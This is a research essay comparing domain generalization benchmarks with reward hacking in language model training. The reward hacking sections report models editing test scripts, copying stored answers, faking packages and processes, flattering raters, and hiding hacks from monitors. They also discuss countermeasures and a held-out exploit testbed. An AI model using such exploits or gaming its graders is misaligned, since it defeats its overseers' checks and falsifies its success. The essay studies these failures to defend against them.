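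The researchers based the four groups on Black identity because an earlier model had done worst on non-toxic comments that mention it, and the accuracies they report for that model come from the test set. This choice may have helped Group DRO slightly, but it can't have helped much, because a version with 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and identities, performed about as well.

### Datasets left out

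Koh and colleagues also examined realistic shifts that reduced performance little or not at all, and kept those datasets out of *WILDS*. A model trained to recognize the kinds of object in photographs taken from cars in New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on a mixture of day and night images, scored slightly higher on non-daytime images than on the mixture. On Amazon reviews, a model trained on data up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on later years than a model trained on those years.

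A dataset of police stops in New York did not qualify for WILDS, despite large differences in model performance between groups. The task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians flagged by the model had one, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not raise the figure for that group (13.1%), so the model's errors did not come from a lack of relevant examples. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the stop-and-frisk policy, suggest that biased policing may have made the records for some groups noisier.

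*WILDS* rejected a genetics dataset for a different reason. The task was to predict where a protein binds to DNA in a new type of cell. For one protein, average precision was 54.1 on familiar cell types and 42.9 on new ones, a drop as large as some in the final benchmark. But separate models for each cell type averaged 62.4, which showed that a single model could not fit all the cell types even when it had trained on them. Training was also unstable, so a better method for handling shifts would probably have achieved little.

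*WILDS* cannot show how often real shifts are harmful, because Koh and colleagues chose its ten datasets for their large performance gaps. Plain training sometimes works well under real shifts, as the datasets they rejected show.

The choice of datasets should have favoured CORAL, IRM and Group DRO over plain training. Koh and colleagues kept datasets on which plain training did badly and the domain labels looked useful, and they dropped at least one where no training method seemed likely to help. This makes the three methods' failure to improve on plain training more convincing. Adding datasets where the shift did almost no harm would hardly have changed that result. However, because such datasets were left out, the comparison doesn't show whether these methods would reduce accuracy in the many deployments where the shift is mild.

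### Later results

*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports that minor changes to the training settings produced relatively large gains for plain training over the original baselines, mainly on the satellite images. On iWildCam, validation scores were only weakly correlated with test scores, which makes it hard to tell during development whether a change has helped.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the WILDS datasets and tested methods that use it, again with limited success. They left the labelled data and the scoring unchanged, so older and newer results remain comparable.

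A few specialized methods have since scored slightly higher than plain training. For the satellite images, Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW OOD WILDS (test)*, a collection of published scores, lists worst-region results from August 2023. Fish, a method that favours training steps that help several domains at once, scored 34.6%, compared with 32.8% for plain training and 31% for CORAL. The listing gives no error bars, and Fish's 1.8-point lead is not much larger than the 1.3-point standard deviation that Koh and colleagues found between runs of plain training.

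On iWildCam, the larger gains came from changing the network. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* gives a macro F1 of 34.6 for the best listed version of CORAL, from 2023. Plain training had already reached 41.4 in December 2022 with ViT-L, a large transformer network. The highest listed score, 46, came from FLYP, a method for fine-tuning pretrained networks, and is close to the 47.0 that the original ResNet-50 scored on cameras it had trained on.

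## Pretraining and what still counts as unseen

When a researcher holds out the photographs in PACS and fine-tunes a network on its paintings, cartoons and sketches, the network has usually already seen photographs during pretraining. DomainBed, for example, starts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's photographs.

Pretraining can change the ranking of methods, rather than raise every score by a similar amount, even when all methods start from the same network. This is because methods differ in how much of the pretrained network they change. A method that changes little keeps whatever the network learned about the test domain during pretraining, while one that learns more from the training domains may overwrite it. The first method can then score higher on the test domain even if it learned less from the training domains.

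### Leakage from ImageNet

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same ResNet-50 in two ways. In linear probing, they updated only the final layer, so the network had to rely on its ImageNet features. In ordinary fine-tuning, they updated every layer. Both methods used the plain training loss. The table gives accuracy on each hidden domain, with the domains ordered by a standard measure of how much their images differ from ImageNet's.

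| Hidden domain | Distance from ImageNet | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

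Training the whole network on the other domains lowered accuracy on the three domains closest to ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on these three comes mostly from pretraining, and they call this a leak of test information. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because good general-purpose features would produce the same pattern even if ImageNet contained nothing like the test images.

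They then tried self-supervised pretraining, in which the network still sees the same ImageNet photographs but not their labels. With a version called MoCo-v2, fine-tuning the whole network scored 57.3% on Office-Home and linear probing only 43.4%. This suggests that the labels caused the earlier pattern, although self-supervised features may need more adjustment before a final layer can use them.

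Yu and colleagues recommend starting from self-supervised or random weights, and testing each trained network on several hidden domains to limit how much a method can gain from settings chosen with test data. They reran ten methods under these rules on five datasets. The average accuracy of plain training fell from 69.6% to 65.7%, and the other methods' leads over it changed unevenly.

| Method | Lead over plain training, old rules | Lead over plain training, new rules |
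|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 |

RSC rose from seventh place to second. Fishr and SagNet, which are both designed to find some form of invariance across domains, dropped from third and fourth to eighth and ninth. SWAD, which averages weights during training, came first both times. So pretraining with ImageNet's labels had not made every method look better than it was, and it may have obscured a gain from RSC.

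Pretraining wasn't the only change under the new rules. Each network was also tested on two unseen domains in two of the datasets, and the hyperparameter search was smaller throughout. Many of the gaps between methods are too small for their exact ranks to mean much. Still, the new ranking agreed better than the old one with a ranking from networks trained from scratch on the two largest datasets. The rank correlation with the from-scratch ranking was 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.26 for the usual ImageNet weights, where 1 would mean the same order.

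### Images that CLIP had already learned

The leak could be much larger with CLIP, whose pretraining data are far broader than ImageNet. CLIP converts an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists similar when the text describes the image. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used this to estimate how well a CLIP model knew each test image before fine-tuning:

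$$\text{AlignmentScore}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Here $f_I(I)$ is the list for the image and $f_T(T)$ is the list for a text containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". The score is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions.

The alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than did a test image's similarity to the nearest image in CLIP's pretraining data, which was only a weak predictor. Having similar images in the data was apparently not enough unless CLIP had also connected them with the right word.

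Teterwak and colleagues divided the images in DomainBed's five non-digit datasets at a score of 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to rise. They discarded images below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often had the label written in them. They fine-tuned on the full datasets and measured accuracy on the two groups separately.

| Training | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
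|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, the best single method, keeps the network close to the original CLIP, partly by averaging the old and new weights. On well-aligned images, it scores within about 6 points of a network trained on the test domain, but on the others it is almost 19 points behind. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and learn few new features that generalize.

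The table only partly supports that conclusion, because CLIPood still beats plain training by 10 points on the poorly aligned images. Much of the gap between CLIPood and the network trained on the test domain on those images comes from the camera-trap pictures in Terra Incognita, where CLIPood scored 19.9% and that network scored 83.2%. On the other four datasets, CLIPood beats plain training by about 12 points on both poorly aligned and well-aligned images, though the well-aligned images left little room for a larger gain.

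A low alignment score also doesn't show that an image was new to CLIP. Scores tended to be lower when the object was small, and even models trained on the test domain did worse on the poorly aligned group. The split therefore reflects how hard an image is as well as how familiar it is.

### Removing a visual style from pretraining

A more direct test is to remove a style from the pretraining data and train again from scratch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for renditions, its term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures with simplified textures. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still included the style.

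The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that recognize natural images and renditions. They ran these classifiers on about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and kept only the images classified with high confidence. This produced separate sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each.

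| Pretraining images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. Adding only renditions restored the score, as the third row shows, so the drop was not due to the filter removing useful images of other kinds. The ratio between the first two models stayed about the same from 4 million training images to 57 million. Models still generalized to some extent, since those that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

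Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that CLIP's success on sketches is weak evidence that it can handle a style absent from its training data. They did not compare domain generalization methods, so their experiment doesn't show whether CLIPood's or MIRO's lead would shrink on such a style. Rerunning the DomainBed comparison with their filtered model as the starting point would help answer that. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead makes an existing CLIP model forget some domains, which takes less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but it is hard to be sure that the model has forgotten everything relevant.

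Using test data newer than the model doesn't solve the problem either, because the data can still come from a domain the model saw in pretraining. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested forecasting models on data from 2026, after all the models had been released. Wikipedia page views had dominated the pretraining data of one model family, TimesFM. When TimesFM models were ranked against a rival family on the same series, they placed 0.53 ranks ahead on Wikipedia data and 0.09 ahead elsewhere. The effect is modest and could have another cause.

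### When pretraining is part of the product

A reasonable objection to this filtering is that a test that removes the effect of pretraining may rank methods for a situation no user will face. A hospital that buys an image classifier will get one built on a pretrained network, and won't care whether it learned to handle the hospital's slides during pretraining or fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues defend their use of CLIP as more realistic, and Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants the best test performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available.

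The disagreement mostly disappears once we separate the question of whether a finished system works from the question of whether a method helps a model generalize from its training domains. We should answer the first by testing the system, with all its pretraining, on the domains it will be used in. The second requires a test domain that pretraining did not cover, and the same starting network for every method. A high score on the first test can't show that the method helped, because the pretrained network may account for the whole score.

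The second question still matters to users whose data are rare on the web. On the complete Terra Incognita dataset, CLIP without fine-tuning scored 33.2%, CLIPood 58.5% and a network trained on the test domain 92.4%. On PACS, all three scored about 97%. Someone who judged CLIPood by PACS would greatly overestimate its performance at a new camera site.

### Language models that already know the exploit

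Researchers can remove an exploit from every training task in a reward hacking experiment, but the model may still have read about it during pretraining. The closest counterpart to removing renditions is an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. When asked to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The models only chose between written options, so these rates don't measure reward hacking.

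Hu, Wright and colleagues measured this more directly in preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One model's hack rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% when the documents described Anthropic's Claude as prone to hacking, and fell to 3.5% when they described it as never hacking. Realistic further training mostly removed the effect. But in another experiment, models trained on the documents that described Claude as prone to hacking reasoned more about reward after later reinforcement learning, even though they had seemed normal just before it. Checking the hack rate at the start of an experiment could therefore miss the influence of earlier training documents.

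Training on documents about reward hacking can also change how quickly a model learns an exploit. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then gave it coding tasks with exploitable tests. In nearly every run, the model was hacking after 10 to 15 training steps, sooner and more reliably than without the documents. They attribute this to both the factual knowledge in the documents and the positive framing. The model trained without the documents also received hints about the hacks in its prompt, so the framing may have mattered a good deal.

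Training a model to imitate a few hacks has a similar effect. When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack the arithmetic puzzle. They then trained the other models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks, before applying reinforcement learning. Most of these models learned to hack, and one reached a hacking rate of 96%, but Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to hack. The earlier examples may also determine which exploit appears. The model that reached 96% rewrote the test script, while a smaller model trained without the examples changed the puzzle's target number.

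A model may also have been rewarded for an exploit before the experiment. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. Thaman notes that their later training also differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

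In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang chose two older models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, because they wanted any hacking to come from their own training. They describe these models as the last generation before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Earlier training of that kind could hide or alter the hacking. They also tested their countermeasure on two newer Qwen3 models, where it again reduced hacking.

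Choosing older models removes one kind of prior exposure but not their exposure to pretraining text. In Wu and Tang's runs, a large share of attempts rewrote the test function from the first training step, before any reward could have taught the models to do so. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still checked the answer, which was wrong. The models may only have been following a habit, formed before the experiment, of writing tests alongside code.

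## How the comparison carries over to reward hacking

Exploit families correspond to domains, so leaving one exploit family out of training is like holding out a hospital. Most of the other terms from domain generalization have counterparts too.

| Domain generalization | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Domain, such as one hospital | Exploit family, such as altering the tests |
| Held-out domain | Exploit family absent from training and tuning |
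| True label | Result of a secure check of the task |
| Misleading cue, such as colour | Behaviour that earns reward but does not do the task |
| Oracle selection | Setting a penalty's strength by the hack rate on the test exploits |
| Plain training | Ordinary reinforcement learning, or the best simple fix |

Exploit families are less clear-cut than domains. Each tumour image comes from a single hospital, which researchers know before training starts. An attempt at a programming task can be assigned to a family only after someone notices that it is a hack, and it may belong to several. Thaman records every category that a run falls into and uses a fixed order of precedence to pick the main one.

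One task can also contain several exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text. Leaving out an exploit family therefore means closing one weakness in every training task while keeping the others open, whereas leaving out a hospital only means setting its images aside.

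In reward hacking, the counterpart of the true label is a check that the model cannot influence. Thaman's grader, for example, runs outside the agent's sandbox and recomputes the answers on hidden data. But image classifiers train on the true labels, whereas a model that hacks its reward trains on a faulty substitute. If developers had a secure check that was practical to run on every training task, they could use it as the reward and would need few other countermeasures. An experiment therefore has to imitate a developer who lacks such a check during training. Even using a secure check on the training exploits to choose a penalty would be a mild form of oracle selection.

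### Two candidates for plain training

The counterpart of plain training in reward hacking is open to dispute. The obvious candidate is ordinary reinforcement learning with no countermeasure, which maximizes the average reward over all tasks, much as plain training minimizes the average loss over all images. It is also the default for developers, so comparing a countermeasure with it shows whether the countermeasure helps.

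Plain training is usually an easier baseline to beat in reward hacking than in DomainBed, though. In DomainBed, it used the same images and labels as the other methods, and ignored only which domain each image came from. The designers of a countermeasure to reward hacking know that some of the rewards are wrong, because they know about certain exploits or have a monitor that flags suspected hacks. The equivalent in image classification would be to train one method on corrected labels and another on faulty ones, then credit the whole difference to the first method's loss function.

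A fairer baseline uses the same information as the proposed method, but in the simplest way. Designers who know that a model can edit the test script can make the script read-only. Those who have a monitor can drop flagged attempts from training or subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang gave models write access to the tests in order to study hacking. They acknowledge that restricting this access is generally simpler than their method, which intervenes on a model's internal representations.

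Researchers should report both comparisons. Comparing the method with ordinary reinforcement learning measures the combined value of the information and the method, while comparing it with a simple fix measures what the method adds.

### Environment hardening as a simple fix

Environment hardening blocks exploits by changing the task's environment without changing the model. Thaman combined four measures: randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step, limiting which files the agent can read, and protecting the grader with strict format checks and read-only files. Averaged over all models and tasks, the hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. Protecting the grader reduced the hack rate by 41.5% in relative terms, the most of any single measure, while all four together reduced it by 87.7%. After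 Thaman removed a folder of precomputed answers that o3 had copied from, o3 solved the task without copying.

A new training method that cut the hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8% would look impressive compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but these four measures would have achieved the same reduction. Thaman tested models that were already trained, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would turn out if it were trained in the hardened environments. The hack rate also counts only behaviour that matches a fixed set of rules, so it might miss new kinds of exploit.

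Hardening an environment works only when developers can fix the weakness that a model exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks by what they exploit. Some exploit surface features of an answer, such as its length or its flattery of the reader. Others skip the reasoning that an answer should rest on, exploit the judge's biases, or tamper with the environment. Read-only files prevent much of the tampering, but they don't stop a model from flattering a human rater. Flattery exploits the rater's judgement, and developers may have no better check to replace it with.

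Some programming tasks are also much easier to harden than others. Zhong and colleagues automated the hardening with one model that attacks the checking code, another that patches it, and a third that confirms an honest solution still passes. They then tested the patches by having a stronger model try exploits that other teams had published. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster GPU code, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks. This is probably because the KernelBench tasks in the experiment share one checking program, so one repair protects them all. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 hackable command-line environments and describes the exploits as specific to each task, which makes them harder to patch.

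Patches can also block valid solutions. To save computation on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each patch against a single reference solution instead of a third model, and some patches silently disabled a legitimate way of loading GPU code.

Developers also can't harden every environment that a model will meet after release, so a countermeasure that makes the model less inclined to cheat could be worth having even if hardening works as well in the laboratory. To show this, its developers would have to test the model in unhardened environments.

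### Shrinking gains and vanishing leads

The claim that "the same will happen" to countermeasures against reward hacking combines two predictions, that a countermeasure's gain will shrink on exploits it was not developed against and that its lead over the best simple method will vanish. Either can be true without the other, as the invented hack rates in the table show. In this example, the exploit is editing the test script, and both the countermeasure and the simple fix were designed without knowledge of it, except where noted in the table.

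| Training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 40% | 40% |
| Countermeasure, script editing included | 4% | 4% |
| Countermeasure, script editing left out | 31% | 8% |
| Best simple fix, script editing left out | 39% | 8% |

In case A, the countermeasure lowers the hack rate by 36 points when its training includes script editing and by 9 points when it doesn't. The retained gain is

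$$\frac{40-31}{40-4}=\frac{9}{36}=25\%$$

Most of the gain is lost, but the countermeasure is still 8 points better than the simple fix. In case B, the retained gain is 32/36, or 89%, but the countermeasure is no better than the simple fix. This could happen if the simple fix consisted of running the grading on a separate machine, which would stop many kinds of tampering that its designers had not anticipated.

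A developer in case A should use the countermeasure but not expect a hack rate of 4% on new exploits, while a developer in case B can save effort by using the simple fix. Both predictions would be true if the last two rates in a column were 31%.

In DomainBed, earlier methods lost their published lead because plain training received the same network, augmentation and tuning. Those published gains were already measured on hidden domains, so the comparison could not show how much a gain shrinks between familiar domains and new ones. *WILDS* does measure a fall between familiar and new domains, but mainly in the accuracy of plain training, not in a method's advantage over it. These benchmarks therefore can't support a prediction that a method against reward hacking will keep little of its gain in new settings, and evidence for that has to come from experiments on reward hacking.

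### Training as a search for exploits

The slides from a new hospital are the same whichever method trained the classifier, but a countermeasure against reward hacking changes which exploits the model finds, because reinforcement learning is partly a search for whatever earns reward. In the environments used in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), penalizing flagged hacks taught models to hack in undetected ways.

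Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of change with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. They call any measurable property of a model's attempts a trait. If the trait can be read from the attempt itself, its average level *T* changes in one training step by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Here *s* is the attempt's score for the trait, for example 1 if it uses a certain exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *ω* is the attempt's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait tend to become more likely. An exploit that appears in no attempts has zero covariance, so it cannot spread, but one that appears in a few attempts can spread quickly if those attempts receive above-average reward.

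A made-up example shows how blocking one exploit can make another spread faster. Suppose 89% of attempts are honest and pass 30% of the time, 10% edit the test script, and 1% look up the stored answers. Both exploits always pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1. For simplicity, suppose each training step multiplies an attempt's probability by its reward divided by the average reward. The average is 0.89 × 0.3 + 0.11 = 0.377, so the share of lookups rises from 1% to 1% / 0.377, or 2.7%. If developers make the script read-only before this step, the edits earn nothing and the average drops to 0.277, so the share of lookups rises from 1% to 3.6% instead.

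A fixed list of exploits can therefore be a misleading test of an environment's safety. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks and told stronger models to attack them. Their first step was to move the grading to a separate sandbox and copy only the agent's output into it. The table shows how often attacks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded.

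| State of the tasks | Attacks guided by published exploits | Attacks by a model that could read the checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Separate sandbox | 3.9% | 89.9% |
| After repeated attacks and repairs | 2.3% | 49.3% |

The sandbox stopped nearly all the published exploits, but a model that could study the code and devise a new attack succeeded about as often as before. Searching for new attacks after every repair worked better than collecting attacks once and making a single repair. With access to the code, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded 63.1% of the time against the first approach and 72.5% against the best version of the second.

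These models were told to cheat, and a model in training usually can't read the checking code, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a normal hack rate. But a training run makes a very large number of attempts and reinforces any exploit that earns reward. Nothing similar happens in image benchmarks, where hospitals don't change their stains in response to what a classifier has learned.

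### How cheating and restraint spread

Learning to ignore the shade of a stain does little to help a classifier ignore brightness. Different exploits may have more in common than shade and brightness do if, as Khalifa and colleagues concluded, a model learns a general disposition to exploit its reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that training on gaming code tests raised the rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the reward favoured flattery. Training on flattery raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

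A countermeasure that weakened this disposition could have a high retained gain even on an exploit very unlike those in training. But the spread of cheating does not guarantee a high retained gain. In the same experiments, a hack detector transferred poorly between flattery and code.

Soubki and colleagues show another way a model's bad habit can carry over to new questions. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt and a reward that depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right in at least half of the training questions, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The setup closely resembles Colored MNIST, with the suggestion in place of colour. The analogy with domain generalization works well here, so a simple fix may be to make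 the suggestions no more accurate than guesses during training.

Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and scores improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in domains outside the training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Better scores on such benchmarks also don't show that a model would avoid an exploit that would increase its reward during further training.

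### More variety in training

Training an image classifier on more domains should help expose misleading cues, but more varied training may have the opposite effect in reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking. A model that works out what the grader rewards and aims for that can use the same approach in every task.

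Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 attempts in which to develop. With 1,000 environments, it has 10. A strategy that works everywhere has all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar result with a toy model. In its simulations, reward seeking becomes more likely as the environments become more diverse, provided that it gives a skill advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that a model that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward. A reader objects in a comment that arithmetic also generalizes widely but is not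 reward seeking. The same is true of careful, honest problem-solving, so diverse environments may favour it too. The prediction that general strategies beat local ones is therefore firmer than any prediction about which general strategy wins.

The two fields differ in what stays constant across the training data. In the tumour images, the relation between cell shape and diagnosis should hold at every hospital, and it is also what the developers want the classifier to learn. In reinforcement learning with flawed checks, satisfying the check earns reward in every environment, while doing the task properly earns it in most. A method that looked for what predicts reward in every environment, as IRM does for labels, could therefore learn to satisfy the check. Adding environments with secure checks would not rule this out, because satisfying the check and doing the task are equivalent in those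 environments.

A reward-seeking model would also be hard to recognize from its hack rate on familiar exploits. If training penalized those exploits, the model would avoid them because they no longer increased its reward, but it might still use a new one as soon as it could. Varied training and a countermeasure could then lower the hack rate on every exploit in training while leaving the retained gain close to zero.

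The evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces such models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught them that the grader rewards one behavior while another authority, such as the users, prefers a different one. Versions from later in training were more likely to choose the behavior the grader rewards. vigji tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Both experiments compared different amounts of training, so neither tests the prediction about variety. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of attempts, some in a few environments and others in many, and compare how often they hack when tested on a family of exploits absent from all the training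 environments.

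## Running a held-out exploit test, step by step

A held-out exploit test trains a model with some exploit families available, then measures its hack rate on others. Comparing countermeasures this way requires tasks with known weaknesses, a check that the model can't fool, and enough exploit families to hold some out. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes djinn, a testbed it built that meets all three requirements.

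### Start with a model that hacks

Djinn has about 750 programming problems and 26 exploit types. Each type has its own flawed verifier, a checking program that accepts both correct solutions and solutions that use that exploit. A separate secure verifier accepts only correct solutions. An attempt that passes the flawed verifier and fails the secure one counts as a hack. Every problem description contains a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The hint is made to look like a specification, log or error message.

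EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples of hacks from 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

A countermeasure tested on Qwen would have almost no hacking to reduce, which makes its effect harder to detect. If a countermeasure halves the hack rate from 25% to 12.5%, a researcher needs about 150 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If it halves the rate from 4% to 2%, the researcher needs about 1,140. Someone who overlooks this will find that every method, including ordinary training, ends with a hack rate near zero, and may wrongly conclude that the countermeasure worked.

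The EleutherAI experiment measured how cheating spreads. Testing countermeasures requires a further stage of reinforcement learning in which the flawed verifiers supply the reward. That stage may not produce much hacking either, since hacking grew about five times more slowly than reward when EleutherAI tried it with smaller Qwen 3 models. The researcher should therefore first run ordinary training and check that the model hacks. This check should use only the training families, leaving out a few in turn, because if it used the test families, they would no longer be held out.

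### Name the families and give a reason for the grouping

A researcher can group exploits by repair, putting two together if one change to the checking program would stop both, or by transfer, putting two together if a model or detector that learns one also does well on the other. The two methods can produce different groups. For example, flattery and padded answers might count as one family by transfer, since detectors in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* transferred well between them, but no single repair would stop both.

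One dataset in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacks, has 54 subcategories, and holding out just one might leave several near-copies of it in training. Djinn partly shares this problem. A later version has 14 training types and 12 test types, and EleutherAI says the two sets were "highly aligned in style, format and genre". Each set has four types in which the checker leaves the expected answers where the program can reach them, and a type in which a certain piece of text in the program switches the tests off. So a model that has learned to look for leaked answers is partly prepared for the test.

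If the grouping is too fine, the countermeasure will appear to work on new exploits when training actually included very similar ones. Exploitation will then fall a lot on test types that resemble a training type and only a little on the rest, but the researcher will see this only by reporting results for each type separately. A second split that puts all the leaked-answer types on one side would be a harder and more informative test.

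### Fix the split, and look for leaks across it

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gives an example of a careful split that leaked. Qiu used a mathematics benchmark whose 250 problem templates derive from 100 original questions. The first analysis split the templates at random within each difficulty level, so no template was on both sides. But the smaller side drew on roughly 35 original questions, and in 20 random splits, between 28 and 37 of them also appeared on the other side at another difficulty level. Qiu then split by original question instead, and the main predictions hardly changed. The leak was mostly harmless in this case, but Qiu had to redo the split to find that out.

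In djinn, the same programming problem might appear in the training set with a training exploit and in the test set with a test exploit. A worse leak would occur if the flawed verifier for a test type also accepted a training exploit, because the model could then hack a supposedly unseen type with a trick it already knew. EleutherAI's *Djinn* (2025) documentation describes a check for this, which runs each verifier on exploits from the other types. Two more checks confirm that correct solutions pass both the flawed and the secure verifier, and that the secure verifier rejects the exploit.

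These checks use known examples, but a model may find a flaw nobody planned, so EleutherAI advises reading successful hacks by hand. If hacks on a test type use a training exploit, the split has leaked, and the researcher should repair the verifier before comparing methods.

### Tune every method equally, away from the test families

The validation data also has to come from the 13 training types. For example, a researcher could train on nine of them, choose settings by the hack rate on the other four, and then retrain on all 13 with those settings. Choosing by the hack rate on the nine would favour a method that suppresses only the exploits it was trained on, for the same reason that training-domain validation favoured models that relied on colour in Colored MNIST. Rankings based on four types are noisy, so it helps to rotate which four are used for validation.

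The selection rule also needs a condition on task success, because otherwise the search can choose a penalty so strong that the model stops solving problems. For example, the rule could pick the setting with the lowest validation hack rate among those whose true success rate is within two points of ordinary training. Both rates come from the secure verifier, so this is a mild form of oracle selection, but every method in the comparison uses the same information.

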